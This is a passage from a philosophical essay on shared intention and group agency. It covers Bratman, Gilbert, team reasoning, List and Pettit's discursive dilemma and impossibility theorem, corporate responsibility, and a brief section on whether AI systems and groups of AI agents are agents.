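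The philosopher David Velleman raised a more general problem. He argued that to intend something is to settle that it will happen, and I can't settle whether we go for a walk, because you have a say in it. Bratman replied that we often intend things that depend on more than ourselves, provided we can predict the rest. I can intend to sunbathe this afternoon if I have good reason to expect sun. Similarly, I can intend that we walk if I can predict that you will want to, provided I do. You still make your own choice, even though I rely on a prediction of it, as I do with the weather.

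Bratman also responds to Searle's worry about circularity. All three people on Fifth Avenue are walking together in the thin sense that they are moving down the same street side by side. The companions' intentions can refer to walking together in this sense, and the other conditions then make the walk a shared activity.

### Joint commitment

Margaret Gilbert starts from what people owe one another. Suppose Jack and Sue are out for a walk, and Jack strides ahead too fast for her to keep up. Sue is entitled to rebuke him, but a stranger walking beside her would not be. Gilbert infers that Jack and Sue have a joint commitment. People enter one when each openly expresses readiness to do so. Each then owes it to the others to do their part, and no party can cancel the commitment alone. Gilbert calls people who are jointly committed a "plural subject".

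This account fits the business-school case best, because people who make a pact openly express to each other their readiness to commit. A graduate who made the pact needs his classmates' consent to leave for a monastery, while one who made no pact may surprise them by leaving but doesn't owe them anything.

The case of the graduates also shows how Gilbert's view differs from Bratman's. Suppose that ten years later everyone in the pact has secretly stopped caring about humanity and stays in business only for the money. For Bratman, they no longer share an intention, because it consisted of personal intentions that they have given up. Gilbert argues in *Shared intention and personal intentions* that a shared intention can exist without matching personal ones. On her view the graduates still share theirs, because nobody has released anyone from the pact. This explains why a graduate who finally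 admitted the truth would owe the others an apology, but the pact no longer explains what any of them do at work.

The main objection to Gilbert is that people can act together without owing each other anything. Bratman imagines two admirers of the novelist Ayn Rand who sing a duet after telling each other that neither is obliged to continue. He also thinks partners in something as wicked as ethnic cleansing can't owe it to each other to carry on. Gilbert replies that these obligations are not moral, so they can hold even between criminals or when one partner has coerced the other into joining. Bratman doubts such obligations exist, and thinks a criminal who insists on one may be bluffing.

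The duet is a harder case for Gilbert than the crime, because the singers have openly disclaimed the kind of obligation she has in mind. She could say that each has given the other permission in advance to stop, but then the commitment barely constrains them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, her idea might be more widely accepted if it allowed people to withdraw without the others' agreement. Sue would still have the right to complain if Jack raced ahead without a word, but Jack would be free to say that he is going home.

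### Hi-Lo and the question "what should we do?"

In a Nash equilibrium, each player in a game does the best she can for herself, given what the others are doing. Gold and Sugden argue that philosophers' accounts of acting together have trouble excluding equilibria in which nobody cooperates. In their example, two people want the same resource. If they share it, each gets 2. If one demands everything and the other backs down, they get 3 and 0, and if both fight for it, each loses 5. Suppose everyone knows that the person in the first position always demands everything and the person in the second always backs down. Their intentions fit together and are common knowledge, but the person who gets nothing isn't taking part in a joint project.

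Bratman would answer that each of these people expects the other's move but doesn't intend it, as with the stranger on Fifth Avenue. Gold and Sugden think we should look instead at the reasoning that led to the intentions. Their main example is Hi-Lo, a game in which two players choose separately and cannot talk.

| | Partner chooses High | Partner chooses Low |
|---|---|---|
| You choose High | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
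| You choose Low | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Almost anyone can see that both should choose High, but standard game theory can't explain why. Say you think your partner will choose High with probability p. High then gives you 2p on average and Low gives you 1 − p, so High is better if p is above 1/3. But your partner reasons the same way, so her choice depends on what she expects from you. You will both choose High if you both expect it, and the same is true of Low. Both outcomes are Nash equilibria, and the assumption that each player responds well to her beliefs doesn't determine which beliefs she should have.

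One solution is to assume that your partner is equally likely to choose High or Low. With p at 1/2, High is clearly better. Gold and Sugden accept that this leads to High, but it means treating your partner as if she were choosing at random. It would be strange if perfectly rational players could solve such an easy game only by assuming that the other wasn't reasoning.

Gold's *Team Reasoning* describes a different solution, which the economists Robert Sugden and Michael Bacharach proposed separately. A player can ask "what should we do?" instead of "what should I do?" She looks at the four combinations of choices, sees that High-High is best for the pair, and does her part in it. She doesn't need to predict her partner's choice first, but it must be common knowledge that both of them think of themselves as a team and want the best result for it.

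Team reasoning can also account for the business-school graduates. Gold and Sugden point out that the same behaviour can come from individual or team reasoning. The graduates without a pact each asked what they should do themselves, while those with a pact asked what they should do together to help humanity, concluded that each of them should be selfish, and each did their part. The "we" that Searle thought irreducible then appears in the question the graduates ask, so we don't need a special kind of intention. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that it is still unclear whether someone who reasons this way remains committed to the whole project or only to her own part.

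### When a partner may not reason as a team

In Hi-Lo, the two players want the same outcome. In a prisoner's dilemma, like the one the two loyal delegates faced earlier, each player does better by defecting, even though both would be better off if they both cooperated. The payoffs here are only illustrative.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 2, 2 | −4, 3 |
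| You defect | 3, −4 | 0, 0 |

A player who asks what the two of them should do will want both to cooperate. But her partner may not think of them as a team, and then she loses 4. Bacharach thought that whether the idea of "we" comes to mind depends on how a person happens to see the situation. Let w be the probability that a player reasons as a team member, independently of the other player, and suppose that anyone who doesn't will defect. The cooperative plan tells team reasoners to cooperate. It has three possible results:

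| Who cooperates | Probability | Average payoff per player |
|---|---|---|
| Both | w² | 2 |
| Only one | 2w(1 − w) | (3 − 4)/2 = −0.5 |
| Neither | (1 − w)² | 0 |

Multiplying each payoff by its probability and adding them up gives

2w² − w(1 − w) = w(3w − 1).

If both players defect, their average payoff is 0, so the cooperative plan is better only when w is above one third. With w at 0.5, the players average 0.25 each. With w at 0.2, they lose an average of 0.08 each, so a team reasoner should conclude that the pair does best if both defect. A plan in which only one player cooperates would always do worse than both defecting, because payoffs of 3 and −4 average −0.5.

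The average combines unequal outcomes. When w is 0.5, those who cooperate lose 1 on average, while those who defect gain 1.5. The plan still counts as a success because a team reasoner cares about both players, including one who takes advantage of her. For her to do better herself than under general defection, w would have to be above two thirds.

The threshold also depends on the payoffs. In Gold and Sugden's version of the dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each player 3, mutual defection gives each 2, and one-sided defection gives the defector 4 and the cooperator 1. A single cooperator therefore raises the total from 4 to 5, so cooperation is best for the pair however rare team reasoners are.

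People sometimes keep their side of a plan even when, by this calculation, they should not. Ludwig describes two thieves who have agreed never to confess. The police interrogate them separately, and each comes to think the other will probably confess, but both stay silent. They have acted together to frustrate the police, even though neither expected the other to do his part. Gilbert's account handles this case better than team reasoning does, because the thieves' agreement still binds them after they lose confidence in each other. The case is also a counterexample to any theory on which people must expect each other to do their parts in order to act together.

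### Do people reason this way?

Gold and Sugden report that Nicholas Bardsley and colleagues gave 56 students two Hi-Lo games with neutral labels. In one, High paid ten times as much as Low, and in the other the ratio was only 10 to 9. In each game 54 of the 56 chose High. The students clearly had no trouble with the problem that standard game theory can't solve, but we can't tell from their choices how they solved it, because a student who assumed that her partner was tossing a coin would also have chosen High in both games.

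Prisoner's dilemmas raise a similar difficulty. In experiments where people play once, anonymously and for money, typically 40% to 50% cooperate. If all the cooperators were team reasoners, w would be high enough for the cooperative plan to succeed with the payoffs above. But some may have cooperated out of kindness or a sense of fairness, which are individual motives.

Other experiments used games in which the theories predict different choices. In 2008 Andrew Colman, Briony Pulford and Jo Rose found that most players preferred the option that was best for the group over the one that formed the only equilibrium. In 2010 Bardsley and colleagues published two experiments in which players tried to match a partner's choice. The results of one fitted team reasoning, while those of the other fitted a rival theory in which each player guesses what others are inclined to pick. Bardsley and colleagues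 concluded that how people reason depends on the setting. So some people probably team-reason some of the time, but a high rate of cooperation is weak evidence of it.

### A team without a further agent

Team reasoning shows that people can treat a group as the unit of deliberation, by working out what the group should do and acting on the answer. It doesn't follow that the group is an agent in addition to its members. Gold and Sugden make no claim about whether groups exist as agents in their own right. They apply the term "group agent" even to two strangers pushing a car, but they recognise that Pettit would not, because he requires a group agent to keep its judgements consistent with one another. Pushing the car is a case of shared agency, although all the thinking takes place in the two strangers' heads.

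Bratman adds that anything that intends one thing must have many other related beliefs and intentions. Two people on a walk usually share too few of these for the pair itself to count as the subject of the intention. Gilbert would still call them a plural subject. But on List's test, calling them that would have to help explain something about their walk that a description of the two people and their commitments leaves out, and it is hard to see what.

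Team reasoning doesn't determine which team a person should join. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Gold and Sugden regard the arguments for defecting and cooperating as a stand-off, since the first is sound for someone who has already decided to think as "I" and the second for someone who has already decided to think as "we". Bacharach didn't think that people choose between these ways of thinking. The philosophers Susan Hurley and Elizabeth Anderson hoped that reason or morality might guide the choice, though Anderson admitted that she couldn't show that reason requires anyone to identify with humanity as a whole.

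People can also belong to a group without sharing the goal it pursues. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a physics student whose grant exists because the United States wants to beat the Soviet Union in the space race. The student's research and teaching help the country towards its goal, but the student doesn't care about the race and only wants a career and a mortgage. If the United States has that goal, it must have it in some way other than by its members acting together, perhaps through its institutions' decision procedures.

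## The organisation as an agent

Three executives of an oil company vote to join a cartel. One wants to protect her bonus, another has taken a bribe, and the third wants the meeting to end. According to the minutes, the company is joining to raise its profits. None of the three voted for that reason, so we can ask whose reason it is.

The philosopher Peter French, who discussed a vote of this kind at Gulf Oil, argued in 1979 that the reason belongs to the company. On his account, a corporation has an internal decision structure, which consists of an organisation chart setting out the posts and their powers, and rules for when a decision counts as the corporation's own. The decision must be made through the proper procedure and fit the corporation's established policy. The structure turns the members' acts into a corporate decision, much as the rules of chess turn moving a piece of wood into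 giving check. The executives' private motives don't matter, because the vote was valid and the company's policy was to seek profits.

On French's account, Leeson's hidden trades were plausibly not acts of Barings, because they broke the bank's rules. The account works less well when the people with real authority are not the ones shown on the organisation chart. French could treat unwritten habits as part of the structure, but he would then need a way to tell which habits count.

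If a company's views were always the views of most of its decision-makers, calling them the company's would only relabel them. A stronger case for corporate agency needs examples in which a company's view differs from that of most of its decision-makers.

### The discursive dilemma

In *Group agency*, List and Pettit (2011) start from List's functional definition of an agent and argue that some organisations are agents over and above their members. Townsend (2013) explains in *Being and Becoming in the Theory of Group Agency* that they want to avoid two older views. Hobbes thought a group becomes an agent by authorising someone to speak for it. Pettit considers this kind of group agency redundant, because we can describe such a group fully by talking about individuals. The other view, which Pettit traces to Hegel, is that some further force brings the group to life. Pettit finds this force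 mysterious. He and List instead look at how groups form judgements.

Suppose the county's emergency office has a three-member board, A, B and C. They must decide whether a second person should confirm every alert before it goes out. They agree to adopt this rule if and only if mistaken alerts are a serious risk and a second check would not hold up a real warning.

| | Serious risk? | Fast enough? | Adopt the rule? |
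|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | yes |
| B | yes | no | no |
| C | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each member's answers are consistent, but the majority's answers are inconsistent because most of the board accepts each premise and most of it rejects the conclusion that follows from them.

The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager noticed this problem in courts with several judges. If three judges disagree in the same pattern about whether a contract existed and whether the defendant broke it, the defendant wins when they vote on the verdict but loses when they vote on each issue separately. Pettit called the general problem the discursive dilemma, because it can affect any group that argues from reasons to conclusions.

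The dilemma need not be rare. If each board member were equally likely to say yes or no to each premise, independently of everything else, 6 of the 64 possible combinations of answers (about 9%) would produce it. On a very large board, the figure would approach 25%. Real members share evidence and influence one another, so these figures are only a rough guide.

With more premises, a group can even be committed to something that every member opposes. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, imagine three workers who own their company and are deciding whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They will do so if the danger is serious, the guard is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each worker rejects a different one of these premises and accepts the other two. All three therefore vote against the sacrifice, although each premise in favour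 of it has majority support.

### The impossibility theorem

A cleverer voting procedure would not solve the problem, because List and Pettit proved that no procedure can meet all six of the conditions below. Their theorem covers any group of two or more people who have to judge at least two independent claims, the claim that both are true, and the claim that they are not both true.

| Condition | What it requires | What a group can do without it |
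|---|---|---|
| Universal domain | The procedure works for any consistent opinions the members may have | Talk until opinions converge |
| Anonymity | It makes no difference which member holds which opinions | Let a chair decide |
| Systematicity | The group's answer to a question depends only on the members' answers to that question, and in the same way for every question | Vote on the premises and deduce the conclusion |
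| Completeness | For every claim, the group accepts either the claim or its denial | Leave some questions open |
| Consistency | The group never accepts both a claim and its denial | Live with contradictions |
| Deductive closure | The group accepts whatever follows from what it has already accepted | Refuse to draw some conclusions |

The board's case contains the main idea of the proof. Two of the three members accept that mistaken alerts are a serious risk, two accept that the check is fast enough, and two accept that these two claims are not both true. Under anonymity and systematicity, claims with the same number of supporters must get the same answer, so the board must accept all three or none. If it accepts all three, it contradicts itself. If it accepts none, completeness requires it to accept the negation of each, and it contradicts itself again by denying each of the first two claims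 while accepting that both are true.

This argument doesn't depend on majority rule, so it also applies to a two-thirds rule or even one that always favours the minority. It extends to a larger board with an odd number of members by adding pairs of members whose votes cancel out. With an even number, a tie is enough to cause the contradiction.

In practice, groups avoid the problem by giving up one of the conditions. Discussion may bring opinions closer together, and they don't have to become identical, as long as the members can be lined up so that, on every question, everyone who says yes is on one side of everyone who says no. If the number of members is odd, the majority will then always agree with the person in the middle, whose views are consistent. Our board can't be lined up this way, because its answers on the premises would put A in the middle, but A is the only member who supports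 the rule.

Requiring larger majorities also prevents contradictions, but it can leave a group unable to act. With three questions, more than two thirds of the members have to agree, which on a board of three means everyone, so our board would decide nothing. List and Pettit consider it even less attractive to accept contradictions or refuse to draw conclusions, since a group can hardly act on the resulting judgements.

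Voting only on the premises is more practical, and it would commit our board to the second check. But people can disagree about which claims are the premises. B might think it obvious that the office shouldn't slow down its alerts, and conclude that one of the two claims must be false. Townsend describes a more flexible procedure that Pettit favours, in which a group takes a straw vote on each question. If the answers conflict, the members vote on which judgement to revise, and they can choose one they made earlier.

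### From conflicting votes to a group agent

We can now set out the argument for group agents in five steps:

1. A group that acts over time needs consistent judgements.
2. Majority voting on each question cannot guarantee consistent judgements.
3. So the group must sometimes hold a view that most of its members reject.
4. So the group's attitudes are not a simple function of its members' attitudes.
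5. So the group is an agent distinct from its members.

List and Pettit illustrate the need for consistency over time with a political party that votes in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence. In September it has to decide whether to cut other spending. If it votes against those cuts, no government may be able to carry out its programme. Each vote may have looked sensible by itself, but the party's earlier promises limit what it can now consistently say.

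Not every set of people needs consistent joint judgements. Townsend gives the example of a television station that asks three viewers about its schedule. Two want Olympic diving to replace either *Game of Thrones* or *Mad Men*, but two want to keep the first programme and two want to keep the second. These majority views conflict, but no viewer has contradicted themselves, because a different pair makes up the majority each time. If the viewers bought the station, they would have to resolve the conflict to settle on a schedule. The first step therefore holds only for groups that have to act on their joint answers.

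The second step can be proved, though a group whose members mostly agree may not encounter the problem for years. The third step needs a qualification, because our board could vote on the rule alone and take no position on the reasons. It would then hold no view that most members reject. This is harder for a court that has to publish its reasons, or a political party with promises on record. If a group does answer every question, and the majority's answers conflict, it has to go against the majority on at least one question to stay consistent.

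A group can go against most of its members without being a distinct agent, though. Suppose the board lets A decide everything. Its judgements will be consistent, and it will adopt a rule that most of its members oppose, but we haven't found any mind besides A's. French could point out that the power belongs to A's office, so the board's policies and contracts remain in force after A retires. That gives the organisation continuity, but while A is in charge, we can still find out what the board thinks just by asking A.

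Strategic voting is another difficulty. If the board votes on the premises, B can block the rule by pretending that mistaken alerts are not a serious risk, since only A will then accept that premise. C can block it by lying about the other premise, and any one of the three workers can stop the pay sacrifice by changing one vote. If members care only about the outcome, the group will tend to reach the same decision as it would by voting on the conclusion, but with official reasons that some members don't believe. For a group to hold a view that most of its members reject, enough of them must vote honestly on the reasons and accept what follows.

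Whether the group's attitudes are a "simple function" of the members' depends on what "simple" means. Anyone who knows the procedure and what A, B and C think about the premises can work out what the board will decide. List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, accepts that the members' attitudes determine the group's, and claims only that the group's view on a question is not, in general, a function of the members' views on that same question.

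The order of the votes can weaken the link further. Suppose the board votes on its questions one at a time and skips any that its earlier answers have settled.

| Order of questions | The board's judgements |
|---|---|
| Risk, speed, rule | Serious risk, fast enough, so adopt the rule |
| Rule, risk, speed | Don't adopt the rule, serious risk, so not fast enough |
| Rule, speed, risk | Don't adopt the rule, fast enough, so no serious risk |

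The same people with the same opinions reach three different sets of judgements. To predict the board's next decision, we would need its minutes as well as its members' present opinions. This supports the fourth step better than the fact that the board sometimes overrules a majority.

But the fifth step doesn't follow. If the television station used a formula to turn its viewers' answers into a consistent set of preferences, the viewers still wouldn't be an agent, because they wouldn't be acting on the result. The first four steps show that the procedure matters. To show that the group is an agent, we also need evidence that it acts on its judgements and that treating it as an agent explains something we couldn't explain otherwise.

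List gives a separate argument that organisations are agents. If we can't explain how something behaves without attributing a property to it, we have a provisional reason to believe it has that property. Physicists believe in electromagnetic fields on these grounds. Economists treat firms as agents that pursue profit, and scholars of international relations modelled the United States and the Soviet Union as two players in a game. If we can't explain how firms and states behave without treating them as agents, we have a provisional reason to think they really are agents.

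It is difficult to say when treating an organisation as an agent is indispensable to explaining what it does. Aghion and Tirole explain a good deal about firms by modelling the people inside them, so in some cases both kinds of explanation are available. Some philosophers conclude that group agents are only useful fictions, which Pettit denies. The discursive dilemma weakens one simple version of the fiction view, because talk about a group's beliefs can't always be shorthand for what most of its members believe.

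### Does an agent need norms?

For List and Pettit, a robot can be an agent if its program turns its representations and goals into movements. Pauer-Studer objects in *A Constitutive Account of Group Agency* that this functional definition leaves out something essential, because a full agent must also ask whether it has good reason to pursue its goals. List and Pettit eventually add a capacity for reasoning, but in her view they don't explain how it connects with the mechanism they started from.

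Pauer-Studer's alternative draws on Christine Korsgaard and David Velleman, who hold that certain norms are part of what makes something an agent. Korsgaard compares an agent with a house, whose parts must be arranged to give shelter. A badly built house is still a house, but a heap of bricks isn't. For Velleman, an agent aims to act in ways that make sense to it. Pauer-Studer adds that what makes sense depends on what kind of agent it is, which for an organisation depends largely on its constitution and legal form.

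This explains why different organisations need different procedures. A court owes the losing side an explanation, so it has reason to vote on each issue, while a group of friends choosing a restaurant can vote on the restaurant and ignore the reasons. We can't tell from the functional definition alone which procedure suits which group.

Pauer-Studer's requirement seems too strong as a condition of agency in general, however, since a cat pursues its goals without asking whether they are worth pursuing. List can reply that a group may be an intentional agent, with beliefs and goals that guide what it does, without being a moral agent that can judge what is right and act on that judgement. He could also say that checking a plan against a charter is just another function, which a company might assign to its compliance department. Pauer-Studer would reject this second reply because she thinks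 no purely functional description can capture acting for a reason. That disagreement is about minds in general, and facts about organisations are unlikely to settle it.

### How a group could make itself an agent

Pauer-Studer also says that an agent must exist before it can judge which procedure suits it. Townsend raises a similar puzzle by asking who makes group agents, which Pettit says are made, not born. If the group makes itself an agent by deciding to reason consistently, it seems to be an agent already. If the members make it one, we need to know how their separate acts can create a further agent.

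Townsend accepts part of Pettit's answer, that individuals who share a purpose can each see that contradictory judgements would defeat it, so the pressure to be consistent doesn't presuppose a group agent. But he doubts that they can respond to the pressure by acting together. In a joint action, each person intends to play a part as an agent. Townsend thinks that members who reason on behalf of a group stop acting as agents in their own right and become part of the group's machinery, and that nobody can intend to become that. He compares them to someone who hopes to discover by accident that their partner is having an affair. That person can't intend the discovery, because anything they did to bring it about would stop it from being an accident.

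The comparison isn't convincing, because following a voting procedure doesn't stop the procedure from working. A, B and C can each intend to vote honestly, accept the result and help carry it out, without intending to become machinery. Bratman's account of shared intention already covers plans like this in small groups. If the three keep to the procedure for long enough, the board may come to meet the conditions for agency, even though it didn't at first.

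A related worry, which Townsend credits to O'Madagain, is harder to answer. Choosing the order of the questions is itself a decision, and it may depend on further questions whose order somebody must also choose. The table of three orders shows how much the order can matter. The regress can still end if the members start with an order they did not choose as a group, such as an inherited custom or a founder's draft agenda.

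Townsend tentatively suggests that outsiders help to make a group an agent by recognising it as one. People sometimes become trustworthy because others trust them, and something similar may happen to a new company when banks and courts start holding it to its commitments, which gives it good reason to keep them consistent. Recognition can explain how the company acquires obligations and a standing in the community, but it can't replace internal organisation, so a bank could not turn the shoppers in a supermarket into an agent by sending them a joint letter.

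### What happens to the members

The philosopher Carol Rovane (2014) questions the assumption that individual people are unified agents. She argues that rational unity always comes from effort and will, and that it can exist within a whole human life, part of one, or a group. This makes Townsend's puzzle less troubling. A child can start to become a consistent reasoner before she is one, and perhaps a group can too.

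Rovane also argues that when a group achieves this unity, its members typically can't achieve it across their own lives as a whole. Suppose the board adopts the second check and B spends years defending it, though she still thinks it will delay warnings and lead to deaths. At work she reasons from the board's judgements, and at home from her own. On Rovane's view, the board may be a unified agent, and so may the part of B's life outside work, but B's life as a whole is not. Rovane concludes that List and Pettit can't consistently believe both that group agents are real and that human beings are the natural persons they took them to be.

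List and Pettit can answer that B is consistent, because she can believe both that the rule is a mistake and that a board member ought to carry out the board's decisions, just as a lawyer can argue a case she privately thinks is weak. List stresses that members of a group agent can keep disagreeing about its aims and methods, as long as treating the group as an agent still explains what it does. Rovane's claim is more plausible for a closed religious order that governs almost every hour of its members' lives than for a board that meets once a month. How often groups displace their members in this way is partly an empirical question.

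### Group agents and artificial intelligence

If agency doesn't depend on what a system is made of, the account should apply to machines too. List goes further and treats group agents as a special case of artificial intelligence. Agency can run on biological hardware, as in a cat, electronic hardware, as in a robot, or social hardware, as in a company. Like an AI system, a company gathers information from many sources, combines it and revises its plans, but it does so through people and rules. Philosophers have begun to examine group agents made up of both humans and AI systems. The programme for a 2025 University of Oxford workshop, *Artificial Intelligence and Collective Agency*, included a talk on whether such an agent could deserve blame.

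List points out that a company's attitudes depend directly on those of its members. The impossibility theorem helps to answer the suspicion that the company therefore adds nothing to them. He thinks the case for treating a sufficiently autonomous AI system as a separate agent doesn't need such a theorem. Its designers cause it to be the way it is, but its judgements aren't made up of theirs. He compares the designers to the parents of an adult, who helped to make her the person she is but aren't the ones who now act.

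In 1985 the philosopher Patricia Werhane imagined Robotron, a company run entirely by robots and computers. Robotron would have the decision structure that French requires, but Werhane denied that this was enough to make it a moral person. List distinguishes intentional agency from moral agency, so he can agree that a decision structure isn't enough for moral agency. He adds that a company can build procedures for moral judgement, such as an ethics committee, and he sees no reason in principle why engineers couldn't build them into an AI system. Such procedures can still fail in practice, as the review in Shen and colleagues' news task did.

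A group of AI agents combines electronic members with a social structure, so we can ask List's question about each member and again about the group. The impossibility theorem also applies to such groups, because it does not depend on what the members are made of. Three language models that voted like A, B and C would reach contradictory judgements as a group. Copies of a single model may agree so often that this rarely happens, but the group's judgements will then usually match those of each copy, which removes one reason for treating the group as a distinct agent.

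When members have different roles, a group's decisions can still differ from those its members would make. The AI consultancies that Shen and colleagues studied produced proposals that their members might have rejected if they had seen the whole proposal. But we can't tell from one proposal whether an organisation would keep to its goals and correct its judgements over time, as List and Pettit's account requires.

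## Views that place agency in individuals or in networks

Many philosophers deny that an organisation can be an agent. Some think that only people act, so a sentence about what a company did is really about its members. Others think that agency belongs to larger combinations of people and things, or that it is a status people give one another.

### Responsibility belongs to persons

After the Second World War, several commentators held the German people as a whole responsible for Nazi atrocities. The philosopher H. D. Lewis objected in his article *Collective Responsibility* (1948). He said that no ethical principle seemed more certain to him than that nobody can be responsible for another person's conduct. As Fourie summarises his position, respect for individual dignity requires us to accept that only individuals act and answer for their actions. On this view, talk of collective agency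 is at most shorthand for many individual acts.

Lewis was attacking a very old practice. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Moral Responsibility* describes families, clans and tribes that accepted punishment for one member's wrongdoing. The philosopher Joel Feinberg classed this as vicarious liability. The practice may help hold a close community together, but it would also make a German who had resisted the Nazis share the guilt of those who had served them.

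French and Pettit could agree with Lewis about this, since blaming a company doesn't require blaming everyone who works there. Under Lewis's principle, guilt can't pass from one agent to another, but an organisation might still be an agent. To exclude that, he also needs the claim that only individuals act.

### Velasquez's argument

The business ethicist Manuel Velasquez argued for that claim. Velasquez (1983), in *Why corporations are not morally responsible for anything they do*, set aside negligence and omissions and reasoned roughly as follows:

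1. An agent is morally responsible for an act only if the act originates in that agent.
2. An act originates in an agent only if the agent formed the intention or plan behind it, perhaps with help, and carried it out by moving a body under the agent's direct control.
3. A corporation, considered apart from its members, has no mind in which to form intentions and no body that it directly controls.
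4. So corporate acts originate in the members and not in the corporation.
5. So the members are morally responsible for those acts, and the corporation is not.

To test this, suppose the county's emergency board did adopt the second check on alerts. A, B and C retired long ago, and nobody on the present board has ever discussed the rule. One night the clerk asks for confirmation, her supervisor takes ten minutes to reply, and a family dies because the warning came too late.

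The old board planned to have alerts checked, but it didn't plan this delay, and its members aren't controlling anyone's hands tonight. The clerk controls her own hands, but the rule wasn't her plan. The present board did nothing. By the second premise, the delay doesn't originate in any of them. It doesn't originate in the office either, so the third premise holds. The fourth step fails, because an act that doesn't originate in the corporation may originate in nobody.

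Velasquez could reply that the delay was a consequence of two intentional acts, the old board's making the rule and the clerk's waiting, and not a further act. He could add that the present board was negligent in never reviewing the rule, which is the kind of wrong he had set aside. These reasonable answers cover most of what we want to know about that night. List would point out that the office would have delayed the alert whichever clerk was on duty, and might take this as a sign that the rule works as one of the office's own attitudes. But a rule that clerks read and choose to follow could have the same effect. The case shows that there is a gap in Velasquez's argument, but not that the office is an agent.

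Velasquez's other argument is that calling something morally responsible for a wrong means it is liable to blame and punishment, but nobody can punish a corporation without punishing its members, some of whom may be innocent. One might object that prison also hurts a convict's children, yet we don't say that the court has punished them. He could answer that the convict suffers too, whereas only the people in and around a fined company feel the fine.

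### Intrinsic and as-if intentionality

List would reject the second premise, since a company's adopted plan could count as an intention on his functional definition. Velasquez (2003), in *Debunking Corporate Moral Responsibility*, answered this kind of view with Searle's distinction between intrinsic and as-if intentionality. People have intrinsic intentionality because their beliefs and purposes exist in a conscious mind. Other things have only as-if intentionality, as when we say that a dry lawn is thirsty.

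Fourie explains that Velasquez distinguishes two forms of as-if talk. It is descriptive when we notice that a group behaves rather like a person with a goal. It is prescriptive when someone with the authority declares that everyone must treat a thing as if it had intentions, which is common in law. On this view, a court that finds that a company "intended" to mislead its customers has applied a rule about how to treat companies.

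Velasquez also traces a standard argument for corporate agency to the fallacy of division, the mistake of assuming that whatever is true of a whole must be true of each part. Two hundred people can fill a lecture hall although none of them fills it alone, and nothing besides the people is filling it. Similarly, a decision that belongs to no single member of a board may still belong to the members together.

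This is a good reply to anyone who infers "the company decided it" directly from "no member decided it". It is weaker against List and Pettit, because their argument depends on how a group forms its judgements and keeps them consistent, whereas an audience fills a hall without any procedure for doing so.

### Many agents and no further one

Ludwig also thinks that only people act, but he concentrates on what sentences about groups mean. "We pushed the car" could mean that each of us pushed it separately. More usually, it means that each of us contributed to a single movement of the car, and nobody else did. The sentence is about several agents and one event, so it doesn't require a group agent.

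"The company signed the lease" is a harder case, because it has a singular subject and most employees never saw the lease. A company can also outlast everyone who works for it. In *Do corporations have minds of their own?* (2017), Ludwig notes that corporations seem independent of the "successive waves" of people who fill their posts, which encourages us to credit them with beliefs of their own. He explains the posts as status roles. Someone is a treasurer because people collectively accept her as one, much as a banknote is money because people accept it as money. Unlike a banknote, a treasurer has to use her own judgement to do what the role is for. When she signs the lease, she acts as a proxy for others.

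This view accounts for the old alert rule better than Velasquez's argument does. The contributors don't have to be alive at the same time, and none of them needs to have planned the whole. The old board contributed by making the rule, and the clerk by following it. Other people kept the rule in force by continuing to accept the roles of those who made it. We can say that the office delayed the warning without implying that they all meant to delay it.

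The analysis doesn't identify which contributors matter most, and a full list could be very long. Even if a sentence about a company can be rewritten as one about people, the new sentence may not explain events as well. For example, someone predicting what a bank will do next year may know its policies but not who will work there.

### The group as a useful fiction

One response keeps the talk of group agents but denies that it is literally true. In the 1240s Pope Innocent IV, an expert in church law, wrote that a corporate body such as a cathedral chapter is a person by fiction. It could own property and appear in court, but it had no soul, so the church could not excommunicate it and had to proceed against the guilty members. He worried that a sentence on the whole body would fall on innocent members, a concern close to Velasquez's.

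Pettit replied to later forms of this view in *Group Agents are Not Expressive, Pragmatic or Theoretical Fictions* (2014). Moen explains these three kinds of fiction in *Groups as fictional agents* (2023). An expressive fiction is a figure of speech. The nineteenth-century legal theorist John Austin, for example, spoke of groups as agents only to keep the discussion brief. A pragmatic fiction lets someone speak for the group, as Hobbes thought a ruler or the majority of an assembly could. A theoretical fiction helps us predict events, as when scholars of international relations write that country A "wants" to cut its defence spending but "believes" that country B won't cut its own.

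Pettit thinks that some talk about groups is metaphorical. People can say that the bond market is nervous without believing that it has a mind. But fictionalists take a group's attitudes to stand for those of its members, and Pettit thinks the discursive dilemma rules this out when a group acts on judgements that most of its members reject. He concludes that those judgements must belong to the group itself.

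Moen accepts that majority views can conflict but denies that the group therefore controls its own judgements. He relies on Dennett's principle that we should credit a system with no more intelligence or rationality than we need to understand its behaviour. People inside the group can control the result by setting the agenda. On the county board, for example, a chair who knows how the members will vote can determine the outcome on the second check by choosing the order of the questions. Members can also misreport their opinions. In such cases we have to cite these people's motives to explain the board's decision, and Moen thinks a group mind would add nothing to the explanation.

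He adds that strategic voting makes even the theoretical fiction less useful. If B lies to block the check, the minutes will record that the board doesn't consider mistaken alerts a serious risk. Someone who relied on the minutes would expect the board to turn down insurance against mistaken alerts. But A and B both think the risk is serious and have no reason to lie this time, so they will vote to buy the insurance.

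Moen's case is strongest for a small board whose members know one another's opinions. A chair needs some idea of how a vote will go in order to steer it, and a company with thousands of employees and an inherited order of business may have nobody who can steer its decisions. Moen concedes that no single person need be in control, and says what matters is that the reasoning happens in individual minds. But which description best explains the outcome has to depend on how well each one predicts what the group does, not on where the reasoning happens.

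### Consciousness, explanation or words

These disputes are partly about whether an agent has to be conscious. Velasquez would presumably change his mind if we discovered that a company was conscious. List thinks a company can be an agent without being conscious, and he has tentatively argued that group agents do lack conscious experience. The two agree about what companies are like. If an agent does have to be conscious, an AI system that isn't conscious can't be one, however well it plans.

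Pettit and Moen disagree about explanation. Both start from roughly List's definition of an agent, and both want to posit no more minds than they need. Evidence about how groups behave could therefore settle their disagreement, at least for particular groups.

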